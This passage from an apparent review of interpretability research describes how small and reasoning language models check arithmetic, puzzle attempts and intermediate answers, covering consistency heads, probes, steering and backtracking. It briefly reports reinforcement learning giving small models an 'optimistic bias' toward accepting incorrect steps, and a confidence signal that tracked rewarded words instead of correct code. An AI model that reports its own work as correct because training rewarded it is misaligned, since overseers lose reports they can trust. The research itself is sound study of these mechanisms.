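The signals also differed in how well they predicted whether the answer was correct after the user offered a wrong one. The likelihood's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.630, and the probe's fell from 0.848 to 0.649 on questions it had not been trained on, while P(True) stayed at about 0.86. Asking the model whether its answer was true therefore gave the most reliable signal in this test, which counts against the idea that self-evaluation only repeats the model's commitment. Stated confidence was much worse than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.564 before the follow-up and 0.729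 after it. Tran cites another study by Kumaran in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

Tran's results are also relevant to the improvement in Gemma's second answers. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of his 200 questions wrong and corrected none of them when he asked again. In the April study, the same model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 58.5% to 63.2% between its first and second answers. Tran told the model to be brief and to keep its answer unless it was sure it was wrong, while Kumaran and colleagues asked for a verdict first and then allowed a longer answer. Either difference could explain the gain. Repeating the April experiment with a second answer as short as the first would help to show whether the verdict or the extra length was responsible.

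## How small models check an arithmetic result

The DeepMind studies found where Gemma stores an evaluation of its answer, but not which components produce it. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced the components behind a much simpler check, in which a small model judges whether a worked sum is correct. It found attention heads that compare two numbers in the text. The models could also work out the correct sum, but only in later layers, too late to be used in the comparison.

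### Sums with a planted error

In a typical prompt, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. A line of working follows, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the prompt ends with "The above reasoning is". The model's next token is its verdict, such as "valid" or "invalid".

The researchers wrote eight templates of this kind and planted errors in one of two places: the result of the sum ("5 + 8 = 16") or the final answer ("Jane has 16 apples"). The numbers to be added were single digits, and the right and wrong totals were all between 10 and 19. They paired each prompt containing an error with a correct version. A model got a pair right only if it rejected the faulty version and accepted the correct one, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score 25%.

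| Model | Parameters | Error in the result | Error in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5 billion | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3.2 billion | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 89.5% | 89.4% |

These are averages over the eight templates, and the template's wording changed some models' accuracy a lot. Phi-3-Mini's standard deviation across templates was about 27 points, which would fit near-perfect accuracy on seven templates and about 20% on the eighth.

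### Edge attribution patching

The researchers looked for the circuit behind these verdicts by finding the edges that mattered most. An edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token, and ordinary activation patching would need a separate run of the model for each.

Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced the method, and Bertolazzi and colleagues applied it as follows, where P is the model's score for "invalid" minus its score for "valid":

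1. Run the model on the prompt without an error and record the activation z_correct on every edge.
2. Work backwards from P to find each edge's gradient g, which is the rate at which P would change if that activation changed slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights.
3. Run the model on the prompt with the error and record the new activation, z_error.
4. Give each edge the score |(z_error − z_correct) · g|, averaged over 5,000 pairs of prompts.
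5. Keep the 100 edges with the highest scores, and add 20 more at a time until the circuit reproduces between 99% and 101% of the full model's P on another 1,000 pairs.

The percentage in the last step is the circuit's faithfulness. If the full model scores "invalid" 4 points above "valid" and the circuit scores it 3.96 points above, faithfulness is 99%.

The method assumes that P changes at a constant rate from z_correct to z_error. Suppose P were the square root of a single activation that rises from 1 to 4. The gradient at 1 is 0.5, so the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but the true effect is 2 − 1 = 1. On one task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates were typically about twice the true effects and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27).

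Even so, across three tasks, the method was better overall than a slower one that patches edges one at a time at recovering circuits researchers had worked out by hand. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because ranking the edges correctly matters more than measuring their effects exactly.

### The circuit for spotting an error

Bertolazzi and colleagues used only pairs that the model had judged correctly, so their circuits cover only successful checks. For each template, a circuit of 100 to 900 edges reproduced the model's behaviour. This is less than 0.1% of the total, though the total counts each connection once for every token in the prompt.

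Some of those edges might reflect the wording of one template. To remove them, the researchers matched up tokens with the same role, such as "first digit of the result", and calculated

f(e) = (number of templates whose circuit contains edge e) ÷ 8

They then kept the edges for which f(e) reached a chosen threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a threshold of 5/8 left 245 edges in the circuit for errors in the result. For errors in the final answer, keeping only the edges that appeared in all eight circuits left 53. Both circuits still had an average faithfulness of about 100%.

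The two circuits have 49 edges in common, or 92% of the smaller circuit's edges. In the other three models, the share ranged from 75% to 91%. The researchers conclude that each model has a single circuit for both kinds of error. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B circuit contains 196 edges that the smaller one lacks. The shared edges alone had a faithfulness of 72% to 83% in three of the models, but only 47% in Qwen2.5-Math.

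### Consistency heads

Most of the edges are in the middle layers, at the tokens of the final answer. Several attention heads there compare the final answer with the result of the sum. Qwen2.5 treats each digit as a separate token, and one head in its twelfth layer attends from each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the result if the two match. If the result is 16 and the final answer is 13, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads. They also found heads that attend strongly where the numbers differ.

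A check like this does not depend on whether the sum is right:

| Working | Correct? | Do the two totals agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | yes | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | no | no |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | no | no |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | no | yes |

If the models rely on agreement between the two totals, they should miss the error in the last row, where both totals are the same wrong number, and they mostly did. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2 each got about 12% of these pairs right, and Phi-3-Mini got 41%. Qwen2.5-Math, which had caught nearly every mismatch, got 3.4%. A model that only compared the two totals would score 100% on mismatches and 0% on consistent errors, so Qwen2.5-Math is close to a pure consistency checker.

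Consistent errors are also the kind a model is most likely to make itself. If it miscalculates 5 + 8 as 16 in its working, it will usually copy 16 into its conclusion, so the two numbers will agree. This may be one reason models have done badly at finding mistakes in their own reasoning, although the experiment used only solutions researchers had written.

An attention pattern is limited evidence of what a head does. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) criticises circuit studies for making sweeping claims about heads based on such patterns. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested the heads by intervening on them. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts with a consistent error and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from prompts where only the result was wrong. The model then detected far more of the errors. The same procedure worked in the other three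 models, and needed only two heads in Qwen2.5-Math. As a control, they patched randomly chosen heads.

This shows that the verdict depends on the consistency heads. It doesn't show that the model had any information that the sum was wrong, because the researchers supplied the mismatch signal. They also multiplied the patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so these heads may normally have less influence than the experiment suggests.

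### Why the models don't use the correct sum

All four models gave the right total every time when a prompt stopped at the equals sign, as in "5 + 8 =". The researchers traced the circuit for this calculation with the same method, using pairs such as "5 + 8 =" and "3 + 9 =", and found most of its edges in the higher layers.

They also trained linear probes to read the correct total from the hidden states at each layer. The prompts had the same wrong number in both places, so the correct total never appeared in the text. The probes were nearly perfect in the higher layers of every model but mostly failed in the lower ones.

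The order matters because an attention head can only use what earlier layers have computed. If a model computes 13 in its upper layers, the consistency heads in its middle layers have no access to it. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it as a token, and here the prompt already has 16 in that place. The experiment required an immediate verdict, but a model that could write out the sum again first might do better, since both totals would then be in its context.

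Bertolazzi and colleagues use the term "validation gap" for this separation between calculating and checking. Phi-3-Mini's results seem to support their explanation, since it caught more consistent errors than any other model and, according to the paper's appendix, was the only one in which probes could read the correct total reasonably well in the middle layers. However, a caption in the same paper reports moderate accuracy in those layers for Qwen2.5-Math too, and that model caught the fewest consistent errors.

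The different locations also make this check a better candidate for a separable component than the newline signal in Gemma. But the researchers did not disable the consistency heads and test whether the models could still add. The reverse test, disabling the components that add and testing whether the models could still check the result, would be harder to interpret because neural networks are redundant and edge attribution patching can miss parts of a circuit.

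### Moving the sum to where the check happens

If the check fails because the correct total arrives too late, supplying it earlier should help. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers copied the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the result and added it to the state in layer 1 at the second digit.

After processing "5 + 8 = 1", the model is about to predict the next digit, so its state in layer 22 should contain its own answer, 3. The repair adds this state at the position where the prompt has a 6. This probably turns the wrong sum into a mismatch that the consistency heads can detect, although the paper does not report how those heads behaved afterwards.

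Before the repair, the model got 12.4% of the pairs with consistent errors right. The paper reports an improvement of "around 81%". If this means percentage points, accuracy rose to about 93%, which fits the claim that the repair effectively closes the gap. A relative improvement of 81% would raise accuracy to only about 22%. Accuracy on errors in the result alone did not fall much. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini also improved a lot, but Llama-3.2 improved only modestly, which the paper attributes to the simplicity of the method.

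The repair shows that the models already compute the information they need to catch these errors and that their lower layers can use it, but without the repair the information doesn't reach those layers.

### Probes that check the sum from outside

Models may contain information about the correct total even when they get the sum wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on sums such as 327 + 471. It trained one set of probes to read the first digit the model was about to write, and another to read the first digit of the correct total.

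Some of these probes exploited the fact that the hidden states for different digits form a rough circle. If w₁ and w₂ are the probe's two learned directions and x is the hidden state, the probe calculates

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

digit = 10θ/2π

so that each digit takes up 36 degrees, and an angle of 108 degrees means 3.

In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were more than 90% accurate. The model got half of the test questions wrong, so a probe that only read the model's output would have found the correct digit about half the time. Even if the correct-total probe made all its mistakes on the questions the model got wrong, it still found the right digit for at least four-fifths of them.

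The probe might have been adding the numbers itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy. The information needed for the sum was therefore available early, but probes could not read the total until much later, which suggests that the model did most of the addition. The researchers think the probes refine partial and noisy information about the total, rather than reading a clean answer that the model failed to output.

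An error detector that compares the two readings was also more than 90% accurate. The researchers then moved to word problems in which the model writes out each addition, and prompted it to redo the steps that a detector flagged. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the correct steps wrong.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a related check that works on each column of a sum. One probe reads the column's digit before any carry from the right is added, and another estimates that carry. For 7 + 8, the digit before the carry is 5, so the model should write 5, or 6 if there is a carry, and any other digit signals an error.

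In both studies, researchers built the check and attached it to the model, so neither shows that the model performs such a check itself.

### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on larger or more recent models. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested four models, all from 2024, and only on additions of two single-digit numbers. The paper's February 2025 abstract offered the validation gap as an explanation of why "current LLMs" struggle to detect simple arithmetic errors, but the version published that November refers only to "smaller-sized LLMs". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traces how somewhat newer models, including Qwen3 4B, calculate sums, but not how they check them.

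The closest evidence from a larger model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku's concordance heads, which also distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones. Each prompt contained only one total, so Haiku could not have been comparing two totals, and its check was closer to testing the arithmetic. But the researchers used a different method and a few short prompts, and they did not test how Haiku handles a wrong total that appears twice. Researchers have also found heads in a reasoning model that compare its attempts at a number puzzle with the target.

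## How a reasoning model checks its attempts at a number puzzle

The small models in the previous section judged working that researchers had written, but a reasoning model also has to judge its own attempts as it writes them. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces how one model does this in a puzzle called CountDown. Switching off as few as three attention heads stopped the model from recognising a correct solution.

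### A model that labels every attempt

In CountDown, the player must reach a target by combining three or four given numbers, using each one once. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using the reinforcement learning recipe DeepSeek had used for its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for formatting its working correctly.

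This kind of training tends to make a model's output less varied, and here the model settled into a fixed routine. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it made five attempts and labelled each one:

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

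The first result is wrong, since 40 − 14 − 20 is 6. The label only records whether the number the model wrote equals the target, so it doesn't reflect this error. Like the consistency heads in the previous section, this check compares two numbers in the text, so a miscalculation that gave 28 would presumably pass.

The routine made the model easier to study. The model marked each verdict with either "this" or "not", so the researchers could examine its hidden states just before that word.

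### Tracing the verdict to MLP layers

They first converted those hidden states into token scores at every layer. The top tokens in the last few layers included "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" after a correct attempt, and "not" and Chinese words for "does not conform" and "incompatible" after a failed one.

Next, they trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two cases apart, using 327,680 hidden states from the ends of attempts. After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90% accurate. This is not very surprising, because the model is about to write its verdict. Steering was more informative. With the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and a target of 46, the model reached 52 and labelled it "not 46". When the researchers added the probe's "solved" direction in the later layers, the model wrote that it had succeeded and submitted the expression that gave 52. But they published only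 a few examples, and in one of them the steered model treated a wrong total as correct and then kept searching.

The probe also helped them look for the components that produce the signal. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The vectors v are the same for every input, but the strengths m depend on the hidden state h. In each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors closest to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 closest to its "unsolved" direction. Across all layers, these make up 0.9% of the model's MLP vectors. Some of the vectors near the "solved" direction promoted words such as "exactly" and "correctly", and some near the "unsolved" direction promoted Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough".

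Setting the "solved" vectors to zero did not stop the model from accepting correct solutions, so the verdict does not depend entirely on these vectors. The model normally gives "this" a probability of 0.98 after a correct attempt. The paper reports the probability without these vectors as 0.70 in the main text, 0.54 in one figure caption and 0.51 in another. These discrepancies make it unclear how much the vectors contribute, but "this" remains the most probable word in all three cases.

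Setting the "unsolved" vectors to zero as well did more damage to the check, although one might expect that to help the model accept solutions. Lee and colleagues explain this by the way the model calculates the strengths. Each m is the product of two numbers computed from the hidden state, and the first goes through the function

s(a) = a × σ(a)

where σ is the same function as in Marks and Tegmark's probe. At a = −1, s(a) is −0.27 and not 0, so a vector that is supposedly inactive can still enter the sum with its direction reversed. The researchers found that a reversed "failed" vector often promotes words for success. Removing it therefore removes some of the support for "this".

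### Attention heads that find the target

Since the prompt contains the target, the model can check an attempt by attending to that number. The researchers found 33 attention heads, out of 576, that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just written a correct result. (An appendix gives 25, but 33 agrees with the percentage in the main text.) All but one are in the first 22 of the model's 36 layers, and most of the readable MLP vectors are in the second half, so the heads could be activating the vectors.

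To test this, the researchers used 300 puzzles that the model had solved and recognised as solved. They let it write 100 tokens for each puzzle and switched off components whenever it was about to label an attempt. With the 33 heads switched off, the model nearly always rejected its correct solution and kept searching.

The researchers then scored each head by how strongly its output weights would activate the "solved" vectors, and switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time until the check failed. This took only three heads, all in layer 17. Without them, the activity of most "solved" vectors dropped to near zero or below. As controls, the researchers switched off random sets of 3 and 33 heads.

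These three heads are a better candidate for a separable check than anything in the earlier sections, because removing them disabled the check. However, the researchers removed them only when the model was about to label an attempt, so we don't know whether the model also needs them to produce good attempts. The researchers also tested only correct solutions. Without the heads, the model behaved as though it had not found a match, so "not" may be its default label, much as declining to answer is Claude 3.5 Haiku's default for unfamiliar names.

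Removing other sets of heads also disables the check. When the researchers ranked heads by how much they attend to the target, they had to remove eight, and with each of two other rankings they had to remove 17. One head in layer 17 appears in all seven sets that the paper lists, so the sets are not independent alternatives. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they found critical components, not the full circuit. Their scoring also does not account for interactions between heads or any processing in the layers between a head and an MLP vector.

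The larger limitation is that the puzzle states the value a correct answer must have, which few reasoning problems do. Lee and colleagues call checking against such a value "context-based" verification and distinguish it from "prior-based" verification, which relies on what the model learned in training. They suspect that both lead to similar hidden states but did not test this.

### The same puzzle in a larger reasoning model

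They repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger model R1. The prompt contained five solved puzzles in the small model's format, and the 14-billion-parameter model followed that format.

The check was spread across many more heads. The longer prompt left less attention for the target, so the researchers lowered the attention threshold from 10% to 5%, which selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads. Intervening on a subset of 351 disabled the check more reliably than intervening on all 552, but even that subset is 18% of the model's heads. At the 10% threshold, only 0.4% of the interventions fully succeeded.

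Even with the subset of heads turned off, the model usually rejected a correct solution and then accepted it, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Lee and colleagues take this as a hint of a larger circuit. A simpler possibility is that the model used the same heads to correct itself a moment later, since, as the paper describes the method, they were off only when the model was about to write a label.

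### Reading the correctness of intermediate answers

Most reasoning is less orderly than solving a number puzzle. On a maths problem, a reasoning model may write several intermediate answers without a target to check them against. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states indicate which of these answers are correct.

The researchers used five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. They split each model's reasoning wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" began a new line of thought. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each part and compared it with the correct one. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the last-layer hidden state at the end of each part. A linear probe often did as well as a more complicated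 classifier.

These are the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter model. MATH and AIME are sets of competition maths problems, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer well within mathematics but not reliably between mathematics and logic. The table suggests that this is partly because correctness was already hard to detect on the logic puzzles. The probe trained on them ranked maths answers fairly well but was poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.17 to 0.31. The paper describes the probes as highly calibrated on their own subjects, with errors below 0.1, although its results include errors of up to 0.14.

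A probe could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. Its accuracy on MATH was about 65% a tenth of the way through a line of reasoning and 79% at its best. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would almost match the probe's best accuracy. AUROC is a fairer measure, but as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's familiarity gate, a probe could score well just by detecting which problems are hard.

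Next, the researchers used the probe to decide when the 8-billion-parameter model should stop. As soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer a probability above 0.85, they ended the reasoning and took that answer. This used 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy on MATH was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when the model continued to the end. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe method scored 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of answers scored about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens.

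Zhang and colleagues infer that reasoning models contain information about correctness that they fail to use. The 8-billion-parameter model did not stop as early as this information would have allowed, but it may still use the information for other purposes, such as choosing its final answer or deciding when to try another approach.

### What happens when a model backtracks

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back over their work, which is known as backtracking. They frequently do this without finding any error. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, examined three models with 32 billion parameters on maths, science and general knowledge questions. In 84% to 89% of responses, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they proposed it five to nine times on average before stopping.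 *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly reports that "wait" tends to introduce a new idea before the probability of the answer jumps, and often introduces a repeat check afterwards.

A model may therefore backtrack because its confidence is low, whether or not it has found a mistake. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a signal of this kind in Qwen3-8B. They wrote conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. In the first paragraph after the model had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average hidden state before the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule from the average afterwards. The resulting direction should reflect whether things are going well.

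On AIME problems, the signal along this direction fell sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering towards the high end reduced backtracking, and steering towards the low end increased it. The signal was also higher for correct code than for code with errors, though the difference was smaller for logical bugs than for scrambled lines.

However, Jiang and colleagues could raise the signal without improving the model's work. They trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the signal rose when the model used that word. When they told the model to include the word in its function names, it wrote code with fewer comments, as it did when they steered it towards high confidence. The signal can therefore reflect what training has rewarded, even when that is unrelated to whether the code works.

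Cheng and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and derived a confidence direction from the high and low ratings, much as Kumaran and colleagues had done with Gemma. They then steered the model along this direction at the end of a proposed answer, without asking for a rating. Steering toward lower confidence raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by 0.36 to 0.42, and steering toward higher confidence reduced it by 0.22 to 0.34.

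A direction that separated final proposals from earlier ones, by contrast, affected backtracking but had little effect on stated confidence, so the confidence direction seems to do more than promote the word "Wait". When the researchers kept steering towards high confidence after an earlier proposal, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average with little loss of accuracy. When they steered from the start of the response, one model's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, so low confidence early in the response was probably useful in some cases.

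Cheng and colleagues caution that models may normally rely on this direction less than the steering results suggest. Without steering, the signal at a proposed answer correlated with whether the model stopped there in two of the models (0.49 and 0.64), but not in the third, which was distilled from R1. Models also sometimes stopped while still unsure, and their output mentioned how long they had already spent.

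Low confidence is probably not the only trigger. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) searched 32,768 features in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and picked out those that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait". Steering with these features made the model start again, express uncertainty or wrap up, among other behaviours. They tested steering with four of the features on 100 maths problems. Three left accuracy within three points of the original 81%, but one reduced it to 61% while making the responses longer, so more reasoning does not always mean better checking.

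Backtracking can correct errors. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their hidden states without writing out the steps. On multiple-choice questions, one model settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases. In 72% of switches, it abandoned the wrong option whose meaning was closest to the question, compared with 25% by chance. This suggests it was moving away from superficial matches, although only 52% of switches ended at the correct answer.

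### Does reinforcement learning create the check?

Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make more use of checks the model already has. The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who also tested Qwen2.5-3B before its CountDown training. With five solved puzzles in the prompt, it could solve new ones and label its attempts. Switching off the heads that attend to the target disabled its check almost every time, counting cases where it later corrected itself. But switching off the three heads from the trained model was only partly effective. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

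Studies that count phrases in the output disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes self-checking more common. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection and backtracking increased during training, and concludes that the model developed the ability to verify its own work. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate, but that the model did not write "recheck" phrases more often than before. An increase in such phrases doesn't show that the ability is new.

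Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids to find out what reasoning models learn. In each hybrid, a base model writes the text while a reasoning model made from it predicts the same next token. If the two agree, the hybrid outputs that token. If they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's hidden state and selects one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. The researchers then steer the base model towards that kind of step. They measured how far this closed the gap between the two models:

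recovery = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

One 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, its reasoning version scored 97.2% and the hybrid scored 95.5%. The hybrid therefore recovered 26.0 of the 27.7 points between the two, or about 94%. Across three maths tests, the average recovery was 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives an average of 11% for models that had learned from examples of reasoning, but this seems to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. For the four models that had learned only from examples, the average is about 8.5%.

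Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation changes the abilities themselves. This is weaker evidence about checking than it may seem, because the reasoning model's hidden states determine when the hybrid backtracks, and recognising that a step needs another look is a large part of checking. The base model may be able to redo a step without being able to detect that it needs redoing.

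Distilled models can also reuse representations from their base models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from R1 on the same reasoning texts. They extracted a steering vector from each model's hidden states shortly before the text backtracked, and the two vectors were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack, but neither vector had this effect on the base model. The base model therefore already represented something relevant, and training connected it to backtracking. Ward and colleagues don't know what the vector represents. Its direction was often active when the model did not backtrack, so it can't be the only cause of backtracking.

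Reinforcement learning can also weaken a model's self-checking. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers with 4 and 16 million parameters to verify each step of their multiplication, then applied reinforcement learning. The models developed an "optimistic bias", which means they avoided rejecting correct steps by accepting many incorrect ones too.

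## Whether models represent which information is important

Many of the steps that a reasoning model writes make no difference to its answer. Whether this supports another part of the claim about statistical association, that language models cannot assess what is important, depends on what "important" means. A step is important to a model's answer if the answer depends on it, and a fact is important to a reader if the reader would want it in a short summary. Researchers have also called a word important when an attention head gives it a large weight, but a large weight does not establish importance in either of the other senses.

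### Why attention weight is not enough

An attention head converts its scores for the available tokens into weights a that add up to 1. It then outputs

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is a vector computed from the hidden state at that token. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with a ninth of the attention contributes more than five times as much. Later layers may also ignore the head's output, or get the same information from other heads.

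In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights show which inputs are important to a model's prediction, mostly using text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), setting the largest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged in Serrano and Smith's experiments, although tokens with the largest weights generally mattered more than those with the smallest. The survey also describes a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who gave a simpler network the attention weights that another had learned and found that this improved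 its performance.

Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On explaining with attention matrices* that attention does help explain a model's output once researchers isolate the part of it that affects the output. Even if they are right, the raw weights don't identify that part. The weights also don't show which information a reader would consider important, because a head that links verbs to their subjects will give a subject a large weight even in a trivial sentence.

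The same problem arises with whole steps of reasoning. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, point out that the attention a step receives describes the model's behaviour at that step, not how much the answer depends on it. They retrained a model to make it less likely to write a given step, and scored the step by how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. In a test on 50 correct solutions, deleting the steps with the lowest scores generally preserved accuracy better than deleting those with the least attention, especially when many steps were deleted.

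### Scoring a step by deleting it

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states indicate which reasoning steps matter to the answer. Importance differs from correctness, which earlier probes had read from reasoning models, because a correct step can be unnecessary.

They used five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and two sets of maths problems, HARP and MATH-500. They kept only problems that a model solved with written reasoning but usually got wrong without it. They treated each sentence as a step, removed steps that gave away the answer, and cut the solution off at the earliest point where the model could answer correctly.

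They then looked for a small set of steps that was still enough, using two scores. Sufficiency is the share of correct answers when the model answers five times from the shortened solution. Attainability measures whether the model might plausibly have written that solution. It uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the average log-probability per token, so improbable text has a high perplexity:

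attainability = 1 − (perplexity of shortened solution − perplexity of full solution) ÷ (perplexity of bare answer − perplexity of full solution)

If these perplexities are 3.5 for the shortened solution, 1.5 for the full one and 21.5 for the bare answer, attainability is 1 − 2/20, or 0.90. Both scores must be at least 0.8.

The search has two stages. In the first, the researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each step influences later ones, and worked backwards from the last step to find those that affect the answer. They labelled the rest "removable". In the second, they deleted the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential, and restored a step if either score fell below 0.8. They labelled the steps they kept "important" and left those deleted in this stage unlabelled.

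One of their problems defines S_p as the sum of the first 40 terms of a sequence that starts at p and rises by 2p − 1 each time, and asks for S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀. GPT-OSS-20B worked out that S_p = 1600p − 780, checked this, stated it again and reached the correct answer, 80,200. Suppose the second stage tries these deletions in order (the scores are invented):

| Step deleted | Correct answers | Sufficiency | Attainability | Result |
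|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying the bracket to 80p − 39 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.94 | Stays deleted |
| First statement that S_p = 1600p − 780 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | Stays deleted |
| Second statement that S_p = 1600p − 780 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.88 | Restored, so important |

The second statement is important only because the first was deleted before it, and reversing the order would have made the first important instead. When Nikankin and colleagues deleted a single step from a complete solution, the answer rarely changed. An important step therefore belongs to a small group of steps that together are enough to reach the answer, but the full solution doesn't necessarily depend on it. The score is also noisy because it is based on only five answers. If a deletion lowers the model's true success rate to 70%, the deletion still passes the sufficiency test 53% of the time.

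On average, the important steps made up 18% to 31% of the part of the solution that the researchers searched. Deleting steps in random order left 22% to 33%, which is only slightly more, and for one model on HARP it left less. The results provide little evidence about self-checking because the researchers cut off each solution once the model could answer, which removed most of the checking that comes afterwards.

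### Predicting importance before the later steps

Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to tell important steps from removable ones, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were small neural networks that read the hidden states from every layer, averaged over the step's tokens. These states depend only on the step and the text before it, so the probes had no information about how later steps would use it. In a second version, the model read each step without the problem or the earlier steps. These are the accuracies on HARP:

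| Model | Step with earlier text | Step alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.6% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 82.5% | 72.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.6% | 70.5% |

On MATH-500, the probes given earlier text were 80.5% to 83.8% accurate. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers reported each probe's best test result during training. They also seem to have split the data by step rather than by problem, so a probe could have learned that a particular solution contained many removable steps.

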